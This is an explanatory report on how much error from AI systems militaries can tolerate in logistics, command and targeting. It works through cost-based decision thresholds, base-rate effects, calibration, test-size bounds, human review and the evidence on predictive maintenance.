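# How much AI error is tolerable in military logistics, command and targeting

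## What counts as an AI error in logistics, command and targeting?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand for spare parts, to draft and compare plans, and to find possible targets in images and other sensor data. The outputs are estimates, so some will be wrong. May an army accept errors more readily when it orders spare parts than when it picks targets? The tolerable error rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a user will accept for a given use, after any checking. Graded limits are rules that demand more accuracy, testing or human control as the consequences of an error grow. Anyone setting such a limit first has to know what counts as an error, and an error in a parts forecast is different from one in a plan or a target label.

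### The three functions and what AI produces in each

Logistics is the supply, transport, maintenance and medical support of forces. NATO's definition, given in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP 4 bite size doctrine*, begins with the planning, preparation, coordination and execution of supply and movement. Military writers also use the wider term "sustainment", which in US Army doctrine includes logistics alongside financial management, personnel services and health support, according to the U.S. Army's *Logistical Impact*. A typical AI output in logistics is a forecast that a part will fail. For example, a model compares the temperatures and loads recorded by an aircraft's sensors with past maintenance records, and mechanics get a warning that a pump will probably fail within the next hundred flying hours. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Air Force's system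 for this work, PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant), as an example of AI in maintenance.

Command and control is the exercise of authority over forces: understanding the situation, planning, allocating forces and giving orders. A staff might ask an AI system for possible plans, which soldiers call courses of action, and get back four, ranked by estimated chance of success. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the tasks that governments and companies had proposed for such systems and found proposals for drafting plans, mapping friendly and enemy forces, and forecasting how a battle would end.

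Targeting means finding, selecting and prioritising targets, matching weapons to them, and assessing the result. The core of this definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's joint doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018). The department approved a new version in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). The typical output of a targeting AI is a box around an object in a drone's video, with the label "missile launcher" and a number such as 0.87.

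Of these outputs, only the label is simply right or wrong, because the picture either contains a missile launcher or doesn't. Nearly every forecast of how many pumps a brigade will need next month misses by a little, so somebody has to decide how large a miss counts as an error. If mechanics respond to the warning about a single pump by replacing it, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Ranked plans are even harder to check, because the commander carries out at most one and never sees how the others would have gone.

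### Why the outputs are estimates

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions that a computer fits to examples. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a toy case. A computer adjusts a curve until it passes close to eleven points that lie roughly on a parabola. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one. In a wide gap between two points, the fitted curve can be far from the true one, but the model still returns an answer for any input there, as it does everywhere else.

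A target-recognition model works on the same principle, with a great many pixel values in place of one number. It computes *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*: how probable "missile launcher" is, given these pixels and the examples in the training data. Nobody can work out in advance, from theory, how often the most probable label will be the right one. Developers measure it instead. They run the model on a test set, which is a batch of examples they kept back from training, and then assume that data in the field will resemble the test set. (Some military software follows explicit rules and does not estimate in this way. Route planners are the usual example. They go wrong when a rule or a stored fact is wrong.)

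A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its own output, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means "right nine times out of ten" only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its outputs are right. Suppose a model labels 100 objects "missile launcher", each with a score of 0.9. If about 90 of them are launchers, the model is well calibrated at that score. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and an officer who takes the score at face value will expect 10 false launchers and get 40. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. One that gives every object a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not much use. Methods for improving the scores exist, but Stadelmann and colleagues caution that they often take a lot of computing power and specialist skill, that many commercial systems lack them, and that a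 model using them can still give high scores to wrong outputs.

Wrong labels and alarms come in two kinds. A false positive is detecting something that is not there, such as a threat, and a false negative is missing something that is. In maintenance, a false positive can lead to a sound pump being scrapped, while a false negative leaves a failing one in the aircraft. In targeting, a false positive lists a civilian lorry as a launcher, while a false negative leaves a real launcher free to fire. Users can usually trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Raising it produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, even though the model is unchanged. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the threshold and a breakdown of the errors by type.

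An error rate per output can also mislead when one job takes many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual-inspection model that is right on 95% of images. Large items need up to 30 images each. With 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, if mistakes are independent. Mistakes on images of the same object probably cluster, which would lower the figure somewhat, but it would stay well above 5% unless nearly all the mistakes fell on the same few items.

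### Unfamiliar data and unpredictable enemies

Models fail more often on data unlike their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily find them in images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks quite different. They also note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains had worked well until 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and the models began to fail.

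War constantly brings changes of this sort, some of them deliberate. An adversary hides its most valuable weapons, so developers have few pictures of them to train on. It may also plant false signs. Maintenance data has a less obvious gap because, as Wood and colleagues note, a catastrophic failure often destroys the aircraft along with its data, so the records overrepresent failures that aircraft survived. A maintenance model trained on peacetime schedules may also give poor advice in a war of attrition, where a commander might want only the most basic maintenance on vehicles he expects to lose soon.

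More data would close some of these gaps, but it would help less with the questions that matter most to a commander, such as where the enemy will move next. Probasco and colleagues compare this with tossing a fair coin. After thousands of tosses, one can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50% and still not know how the next toss will land. They call this irreducible uncertainty. It makes "error" hard to define for forecasts in command, because a forecast of a 70% chance that the enemy will attack is not wrong merely because no attack comes. One can only judge a long run of such forecasts, by checking whether attacks followed about 70% of the time. Probasco and colleagues would also replace a prediction such as "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, which lets the reader see what the number is based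 on.

### Wrong outputs, wrong decisions and harm

A stock example, discussed in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, is a system that labels a child playing with a stick as an adult carrying a gun. If the soldier checks the video, sees a child and holds fire, the output is wrong but the decision is right, and nobody is harmed. If the soldier orders a strike, the decision is also wrong, and the child probably dies. A decision can also be wrong when the output is correct. For example, a system may correctly label a missile launcher, but the decision to strike it may still be wrong because it stands beside a full hospital.

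The same article objects to the phrase "the machine got it wrong". It argues that software, unless hacked or malfunctioning, produces whatever its code and training lead it to produce, and that only the people who act on the output can err. That argument is about responsibility, but an output can still be inaccurate, and one can count how often this happens without blaming the software.

Some wrong outputs come from accurate data combined with a false assumption about what the data mean. For example, a rule might mark every object that flies towards a base at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. That rule could mark an airliner even if the radar measured its speed correctly. The article cites press reports that a habit of changing phone numbers has been used, together with other signs, to mark people in Gaza as combatants. Civilians there also change numbers, because they lose their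 phones or their service.

In logistics there are usually more steps between the output and the harm. If a forecast is too low, a planner orders too few parts, and some weeks later a vehicle stands idle. Whether anyone suffers depends on what the unit needed the vehicle for. But a missed warning about an aircraft part can kill the crew much sooner.

### Who decides, and who can intervene

A decision support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, leaving the decision to a person. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The full definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon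 engages only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a tank the operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its guidance is sophisticated.

A wrong recommendation does damage only if a person acts on it, but people tend to rely too much on what a computer suggests (automation bias). In an autonomous weapon, a wrong identification can lead directly to an attack on a target that no person chose, even though people decided to build the weapon and switch it on.

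Writers on the subject describe the human role in terms of a decision "loop". A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, which is the usual sense recorded in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026). For weapons, this generally means approving each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. When nobody does either, the human is "out of the loop". The same machine can be used at different levels, so its hardware doesn't determine the degree of human control. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. US policy doesn't set a single level of control either.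 Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that no rule requires a human in the loop, and the standard in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### "Military AI" as a collection of different systems

The phrase "military AI" hides most of these distinctions, and Wood and colleagues would like people to stop using it. They sort the systems into four groups, but call the list loose and incomplete.

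| Group | Examples | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software that combines intelligence from many sources; software that proposes targets | Mistaken faces, misread dialects, false positives, users who accept a recommendation too easily |
| Autonomous targeting and engagement | Drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link; uncrewed combat aircraft; swarms | Unreliable or unpredictable choice of targets; odd behaviour when a drone loses contact with its swarm |
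| Process optimisation | Predictive maintenance, aerial refuelling, wargames | Blind spots in the records, conditions with no precedent, strategies that nobody can explain |
| Bureaucracy | Searching policy documents, drafting emails and reports | Invented statements, altered legal terms, tampering with training data |

A few cases from Wood and colleagues show how little these failures have in common. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock onto targets by itself in an emergency, advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. The researchers calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and think it may be too little for a weapon. The conversion is rough, since 800,000 well-chosen stills could show far more variety than a few hours of continuous video, but the underlying concern is whether the missile reliably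 picks out the right object. Office software fails in other ways. A language model that summarises a regulation may replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym, producing a sentence that reads well but changes the rule. GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the US Department of Defense's own policies, largely avoids this because it mostly retrieves documents and writes little text.

The four groups do not correspond neatly to logistics, command and targeting. A decision support system can serve any of the three, and Probasco and colleagues found companies selling single products that build a picture of the battlefield, help with planning and predict outcomes. Different uses can also produce the same error. Wood and colleagues note in a footnote that a system for intelligence analysis and a system for proposing targets may make exactly the same mistake, with the same degree of inaccuracy,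 and differ only in the significance of the output. For example, a model that mistakes a lorry for a launcher could put a wrong symbol on an analyst's map or propose bombing the lorry, depending on how it is used.

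## How can a tolerable error rate be calculated?

The same wrong output can be harmless in one use and deadly in another. To quantify that difference with decision theory, someone assigns a value to the harm from each of the two kinds of mistake. These values determine the probability of being correct that an output needs before it is worth acting on. The harm values and rates in the worked examples below are illustrative.

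### The decision rule

A single alert, such as a warning that a pump will fail, has a probability *p* of being right. Acting on a false alert causes a loss, C_FP (the cost of a false positive), and ignoring a true alert causes a loss, C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Both figures count only the extra loss from choosing wrongly, so the loss from a correct decision is zero.

A user who acts will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. A user who does nothing will be wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

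*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Its usual source in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. If false positives and false negatives have equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. It rises if false positives have the higher cost and falls if false negatives do.

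One minus the threshold is the largest chance of error that a user should accept in a single output. The error rate across everything the user acts on will normally be lower, because many outputs will have probabilities well above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, a user might act on three alerts whose probabilities of being correct are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Their average chance of error is about 5%, while the maximum for any single alert is 10%.

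### A pump, a strike and a ship

Suppose that replacing a sound pump costs 1 unit, for the part and the labour, and that leaving a failing one in place costs 9, because the aircraft breaks down far from base. Mechanics should then replace the pump when its chance of failure reaches a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, even though nine out of ten pumps they remove at that level will be sound.

A deliberate strike is planned in advance against a target that will probably still be there tomorrow. A wrong strike might be assigned a loss of 99 and a missed opportunity a loss of only 1, since the staff can look again. A ship's crew facing a possible incoming missile doesn't have that option. For them, firing at something harmless might be assigned a loss of 200 and failing to fire at a real missile a loss of 800.

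| Decision | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pump | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Carry out a deliberate strike | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Fire at a possible missile | 200 | 800 | 0.20 | 80% |

The strike and the ship's defence are both decisions about what to shoot at, but their thresholds are at opposite ends of the scale, and the ship's is close to the pump's. A single accuracy limit for all targeting would therefore be far too loose for one or far too strict for the other. The ship's threshold also depends heavily on its location. Near a busy civil air route, where the unknown object could be a full airliner, C_FP might be 3,200 instead of 200, which would raise the threshold to 0.80.

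The threshold depends only on the ratio between the loss from acting wrongly and the loss from wrongly not acting. The size of the losses determines how much a check is worth. At a 20% chance of a missile, the ship's crew faces an expected loss of 160 whether it fires or not, so information that settled the question would be worth up to 160. For the pump, at its own threshold, such information would be worth up to 0.9. Graver consequences therefore always justify more spending on checks and tests, but they justify a higher threshold only when the loss from acting wrongly grows by a larger factor than the loss from wrongly not acting.

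People will disagree about the costs, so one way to proceed is to try a range of them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) applies the same rule to software that decides whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual sequence or outside it, and reports results for seven cost ratios, corresponding to thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10. If a decision is the same at every ratio that anyone is willing to defend, the disagreement doesn't affect it. The disagreement can matter for a strike at *p* = 0.60, which the rule allows only if a wrong strike is judged at most one and a half times as bad as a missed one.

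### When real targets are rare

The *p* in the rule is the probability that a particular alarm is right. Developers usually report two other figures, the share of real targets that the system detects and the share of harmless objects that trigger an alarm. Most of a system's alarms can be false even if it does well on both.

Suppose software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. If it detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 95 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 32% of its alarms are correct. Bayes' rule gives this share as *s*π / (*s*π + *q*(1 − π)), where π is the share of objects that are targets, *s* is the detection rate and *q* is the false-alarm rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the rule to the surveillance of people.

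If half the objects were targets, about 98% of the same software's alarms would be right, so a test range with many targets makes the software look more reliable than it would be where targets are rare. An alarm that is right 32% of the time is good enough for the ship in the example but far too unreliable for the deliberate strike. For 99% of alarms to be right with targets this rare, the software would have to cut its false alarms from 200 to about one per 10,000 harmless objects.

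Overall accuracy hides this. The software classifies 98% of the objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example, a terrorism model that always predicts no attack and is 99.99999% accurate. The guidebook directs testers to ask a system's intended users whether they care more about false alarms or misses.

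More sophisticated guarantees can fail in the same way. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, tested a method in which a model gives a set of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. They used 15 data sets in which one class is less common than the other, including one on component failures in Scania lorries. The method met its target on average, but in the most imbalanced data sets it included the right label for fewer than 1% of the rare cases. Setting the target separately for each class raised the rate for rare cases by about 62 percentage points on average.

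A second check can make a detector usable even if it raises too many false alarms on its own. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, imagines a cargo scanner that detects 90% of bombs but also raises false alarms on 5% of harmless items. With 100 bombs among 10,100 items, only 15% of its alarms are right. She suggests sending the items it flags through a second, more expensive scanner. In her example, the second scanner raises 108 alarms, of which 88 (81%) are right. The two scanners together miss 12 bombs, two more than the first scanner alone.

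Without such an arrangement, operators may stop paying attention. Cazares recalls press reports that someone on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 had switched off an audible alarm because its beeping bothered him, and that the radar operator was looking away when a warning of an Iraqi jet flashed up. The attack killed 37 sailors. An estimate of C_FP that counts only the wasted missile or the wasted hour is therefore too low, because each false alarm also makes the crew slightly more likely to ignore a true one.

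### Volume and review

The number of errors depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a headquarters acts on 2,000 of them, it should expect 20 wrong actions. If faster software lets it act on 20,000 outputs with the same error rate, it should expect 200.

If harms simply add up, the decision rule gives no reason to tighten the threshold as the number of actions grows, because each extra action is worth its risk. But the twentieth wrong strike may do more political damage than the first, or a government may have promised to keep civilian deaths below some number. In those cases, the tolerable error rate has to fall as the number of actions grows. For example, keeping 20,000 actions to 20 errors requires a rate of 0.1%.

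Human review lowers the error rate, but how much depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 80% of the errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong. If they correct only 20%, 8% of outputs are still wrong. An army that relies on human approval to make a poor model acceptable therefore needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and correct, as well as the model's accuracy.

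Reviewers also take time and make mistakes, and Singh and colleagues include both in their calculations. To apply their scheme to the deliberate strike, suppose a review carries a loss of 0.1, on the scale where a wrong strike carries a loss of 99 and a missed one a loss of 1. With a perfect reviewer, every report with a *p* between 0.10 and 0.999 should go to review. Suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. At *p* = 0.50, a review then has an expected loss of 2.6, nearly all of it from the chance that the reviewer clears a harmless object for attack, while dropping the strike has an expected loss of only 0.5. With this reviewer, review is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 0.86, and weaker reports should be dropped without review.

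### What a test can prove

Testers have to measure the error rate used in these calculations. If a system's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers have long used such tests on mechanical and electrical equipment, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the idea to classifiers.

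For the deliberate strike, the 300 trials would have to be 300 alarms strong enough to act on, because those are the outputs that could get someone killed. When targets were rare, that strike also needed a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes tests on about 30,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm.

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent, and battlefield trials seldom are. Three thousand video frames from ten flights, for example, cover only ten sets of weather, camera angles and vehicles. In the worst case, each flight succeeds or fails as a whole, so the testers have only ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 26%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that for software in general, 2,000 dependent observations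 can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

The trials must also resemble real use. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the correct figure for German users is 90.7%, which either tester could have reached by reweighting the results. Military testers often can't do this because nobody knows what the ratio of decoys to real launchers will be in a future war. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that performance figures have no validity for operations without representative data.

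Live tests will probably cover only a small part of the conditions that matter, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, which recommends simulation to fill some of the gaps. But it cautions that a simulation may lack a real-world feature the model depends on. And because a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output, good results at two test points do not guarantee good results between them. The guidebook therefore recommends separate tests for average and worst-case performance.

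Worst-case tests look for failures, so they don't directly show how often failures occur. Zhao illustrates this with an old study of large IBM programs, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those would improve reliability less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Zhao also notes that a change in the software, its configuration or its surroundings can invalidate an earlier result. A developer who updates a model every month can't assume that last year's 3,000 failure-free trials still apply. Statistical methods exist for reusing some of the old evidence, provided the developer can justify the reuse.

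### Where the calculation breaks down

The confidence score that users see can differ widely from *p*. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's description of an Air Force test in which target-recognition software had to find missiles from an unfamiliar angle. The software was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Anyone who trusted that score and had a threshold between 0.25 and 0.90 would have acted when the rule, applied to the true figure, called for holding back.

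Errors may also occur together. If 2,000 decisions each carry an independent 1% risk, the number of errors will nearly always be between 11 and 29. If the errors have a common cause, such as an update that mislabels one type of vehicle, there may be none for months and then hundreds in one night. The long-run average and the threshold can be the same in both cases, since the rule applies to one decision at a time, but a commander would have good reason to fear the second case more.

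An enemy will study what the software misses and adapt. The Department of Defense guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of drift, the change in a model's performance as its surroundings change. Once the enemy chooses the inputs, the error rate from last month's tests may be a poor guide to next month's. Errors can also become more harmful. An enemy who knows that a ship fires whenever the chance of a missile reaches 20% can send cheap decoys until the ship runs short of interceptors, so each false positive does more harm than the planners assumed.

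Many people refuse to put a civilian's death on the same scale as a missed target, and the laws of war set their own standards, which a commander can't replace with a private estimate of how bad each error would be. A defender of the formula can answer that every threshold *t* implies that a wrong strike is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed one, whether or not anyone writes that ratio down. For example, a commander who uses a threshold of 0.90 acts as though a wrong strike were nine times as bad as a missed one.

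That answer helps expose careless thresholds, but it doesn't resolve the objection. A soldier who will not fire into a room where there might be a child could be following a rule rather than giving the child's death a very large weight, and no finite ratio describes that conduct. A cautious way to combine the two views is to fix a minimum threshold that no estimate of harm may lower, and to use the formula only to decide how far above it to go.

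### Should policy fix the balance in advance?

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that how to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks is a policy decision, which leaders must make before a system goes into use. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They have only weak clues, such as how it moves and whether its behaviour fits local habits. No policy can remove both the risk of missing a bomb and the risk of killing civilians. Santoro argues that accountable leaders should set how much of each risk to accept, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under time pressure will not decide this consistently.

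He seems to be right on this point. Two crews may agree that there is a 60% chance that the van is hostile, but if one crew's threshold for firing is 50% and the other's is 90%, only the first will fire. Software that raises alerts also needs a threshold, and if no policy sets it, a programmer's default will. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observes that such weightings can embed values in a system.

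Santoro regards last-minute human overrides as the least trustworthy safeguard in combat. He would have operators watch for signs of system-wide failure rather than second-guess individual decisions. He argues that a model can learn any clues regular enough to guide a soldier, and that a stressed soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better in a situation so new that the model fails. To assign blame, he would extend military justice's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the people who design, buy and deploy the system.

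The case against overrides doesn't follow from the case for a fixed balance. Policy can set the threshold, but whether a particular van clears it depends on *p*, and a person on the spot may have information about *p* that the model lacks. Santoro's argument concerns an operator who has no more information than the system. But Stadelmann and colleagues describe a case in which a model gives a site a high score because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, while an operator who has followed recent events knows that the same pattern now comes from civilian logistics. The novelty argument is also incomplete, because a soldier who can't make sense of a scene can hold fire, whereas a model may give the scene a high score unless its developers have enabled it to abstain.

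The consequences of an error also differ from van to van. The threshold for a van on an empty road should differ from the one for a van outside a school, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the mathematics allows a separate threshold for every case. A policy would then have to list thresholds for different situations, and someone would still have to judge which one applied. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to adjust or end the use of decision support systems as conditions change, much as they already do with rules of engagement. This is compatible with deciding in advance, provided leaders keep revising the decision after the army has bought the system.

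Monitoring for systemic failure can also be slow. If the share of wrong strikes rises from 1% to 5%, there is still a 36% chance that none of the next 20 strikes will be wrong, and even when one is, the monitors have to find that out. A person who reviews each strike has at least some chance of stopping the first error. Santoro gives no measurements of how often operators catch or introduce errors, so his ranking of the two safeguards is a conjecture that experiments on reviewers could test.

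## How much AI error can military logistics absorb?

Armed forces tend to accept more AI error in logistics than in command or targeting, partly because logistics already runs on poor forecasts. *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90% of the US Army's maintenance parts, plans demand with about 60% accuracy. It also cites an audit of ten US Navy ships whose spare-parts records were between 83% and 95% accurate, below the required minimum of 98%. An AI model that reached 75% on the agency's measure would still make many mistakes, but it would be a clear improvement.

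### Stock, time and feedback

Supply systems cope with bad forecasts mainly by holding spare stock. Suppose a brigade uses about 100 pumps a month and the forecast is typically off by 20 (a standard deviation of 20). If the errors follow a bell curve, a reserve of 33 pumps above the forecast will cover demand in 95% of months. A better model, typically off by 10, would need only half that reserve. An army can therefore either improve the model or stock more pumps, and for cheap parts the extra stock may cost less.

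Stock also gives a unit time to correct a low forecast, which does no harm if the stock lasts longer than it takes to notice the mistake and deliver more. If noticing takes two days and delivery takes five, a unit with ten days of oil filters doesn't run out, while a unit with three days of filters goes without for four days.

Forecasts that are too high mostly waste money. A unit with too many pumps can send some back or order fewer next month. RAND, a research institute that works for the US armed forces, says the Air Force has excess spare parts when demand falls below the forecast, and shortages and lower readiness when demand exceeds it.

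At the end of the month, planners can also count the pumps the brigade used, compare the total with the forecast and retrain the model. But some parts take two years to arrive, so a planner may wait that long to learn whether an order was the right size. With warnings about individual parts, a missed failure becomes obvious when the part breaks, but a false alarm usually stays hidden because the mechanics have already removed the part. A depot could inspect the part for wear, though wear alone wouldn't prove that it was about to fail.

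### Predictive maintenance, step by step

Most of the public evidence on AI in military logistics concerns predictive maintenance, or scheduling repairs based on signs that a part is wearing out. *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of a tyre. A mechanic can wait for the tyre to burst, or replace it every 30,000 miles or three years regardless of its condition. With predictive maintenance, the mechanic instead uses sensor readings and past records to estimate the best time to replace it.

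The process starts with those readings and records, which can be hard to collect. The Navy increased some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, but its ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore. Some Army units lacked enough portable computers to download the data from their vehicles and aircraft.

Software then analyses the data. The Air Force's main tool, PANDA, uses sets of models that each simulate the health of one aircraft system, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's page *PANDA*. If the readings suggest that a component is degrading or about to fail, maintenance staff get an alert.

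Units can act on the alert or leave the part in place. If they act, they need a replacement, but they generally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one. The Air Force and the Navy therefore had to arrange exceptions for parts that still worked. Supervisors can catch other mistakes. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army was piloting an AI repair assistant that soldiers use to look up repair references and record faults for their supervisors to vet.

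Mechanics often replaced working parts before they had AI tools. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes a practice that Air Force mechanics call "swaptronics". When a C-130J transport aircraft reports a fault that nobody can locate, they replace the part most likely to be faulty, and if that doesn't work they try the next. The parts often cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and in one case the mechanics replaced every part in a system. An alert that is wrong a third of the time might still save money compared with swaptronics.

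Predictive maintenance will save nothing if mechanics stop believing the alerts. When the Navy first demonstrated it aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, in part because some of the algorithms were incorrect. The Navy corrected them, coached the crew and tried again on the same ship, and the crew acted on more of the prompts. This is how supporters hope the feedback loop will work, but the improvement came only after the crew had seen the first version fail. All four services told GAO that maintenance staff were sometimes sceptical of predictions.

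### Savings without error rates

The services report large benefits. The Army told GAO that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Marine Corps reported that its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of action after 18 months. A newer system for analysing C-130 faults has saved $180 million, according to Roza, who gives no error rate for it.

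In 2022 GAO cautioned that such claims came from limited experience and that the services generally lacked measures for evaluating predictive maintenance. Army officials could not show that it had improved readiness. The same year, the DoD Inspector General found that the department had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system.

As of January 2026, GAO still listed its recommendations on metrics and on monitoring results as open for the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps. The Navy had met them, with measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These measures can show whether aircraft are getting more reliable, but not what share of alerts were false or what share of failures came without warning. In July 2026, Air Force officials described most of the service's AI work on maintenance and supply as experimentation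 or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026).

The services do not appear to have published false-alarm or miss rates for these tools. The closest figure comes from C3 AI, the vendor of PANDA's software, whose case study *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2023) reports 92% "accuracy of alerts scored" on Air Force aircraft. If this means that 92% of the alerts someone checked were right, it is a good result. PANDA routinely generates more than 30,000 maintenance recommendations and alerts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System of Record designation*. With an 8% error rate, about 2,400 of them would be wrong, which is probably tolerable for most parts.

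However, the 92% doesn't account for missed failures. A tool that raised 100 alerts and got 92 right would score 92% whether it missed 200 other failures or none.

A direct comparison between an AI forecast and the method it would replace is more informative. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a RAND study, makes one using spare parts for the A-10C attack aircraft. Air Force units deploy with spares meant to keep them going for 30 days, which the service chooses using a model that assumes a probability distribution for failures. The researchers trained several machine-learning models on historical data and compared them with the existing software. The AI made better predictions and was much more cost-effective. But the old method came quite close once the researchers updated it with recent data. Much of the gain therefore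 seems to have come from using the data at all.

### Ammunition for the artillery

Staffs have less time to correct errors in supplying artillery ammunition than in supplying spare parts. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes an AI decision support system to plan ammunition resupply. The system has not been fielded, although some of its components may be in development. It would probably extend the Maven Smart System. Using Maven, 20 people in one Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Faster targeting makes guns run out of shells sooner, but staffs still coordinate resupply by voice, email and chat.

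| Step | Data going in | What the system would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Planned targets, pace of operations, enemy situation | The ammunition that units are likely to need |
| Check stocks | Ammunition on hand and fired, from every unit | A shared picture in near-real time |
| Order | Stocks at depots and in transit, available transport | A draft order that the system keeps up to date |
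| Deliver | State and safety of routes, vehicles, crews and escorts | A delivery plan within minutes |

People would still make the decisions. The draft order would go out only when the appropriate commander chose to send it, and staff would review and refine the delivery plan. Because a new plan would take only minutes, staff could use the time saved to react faster or compare more options.

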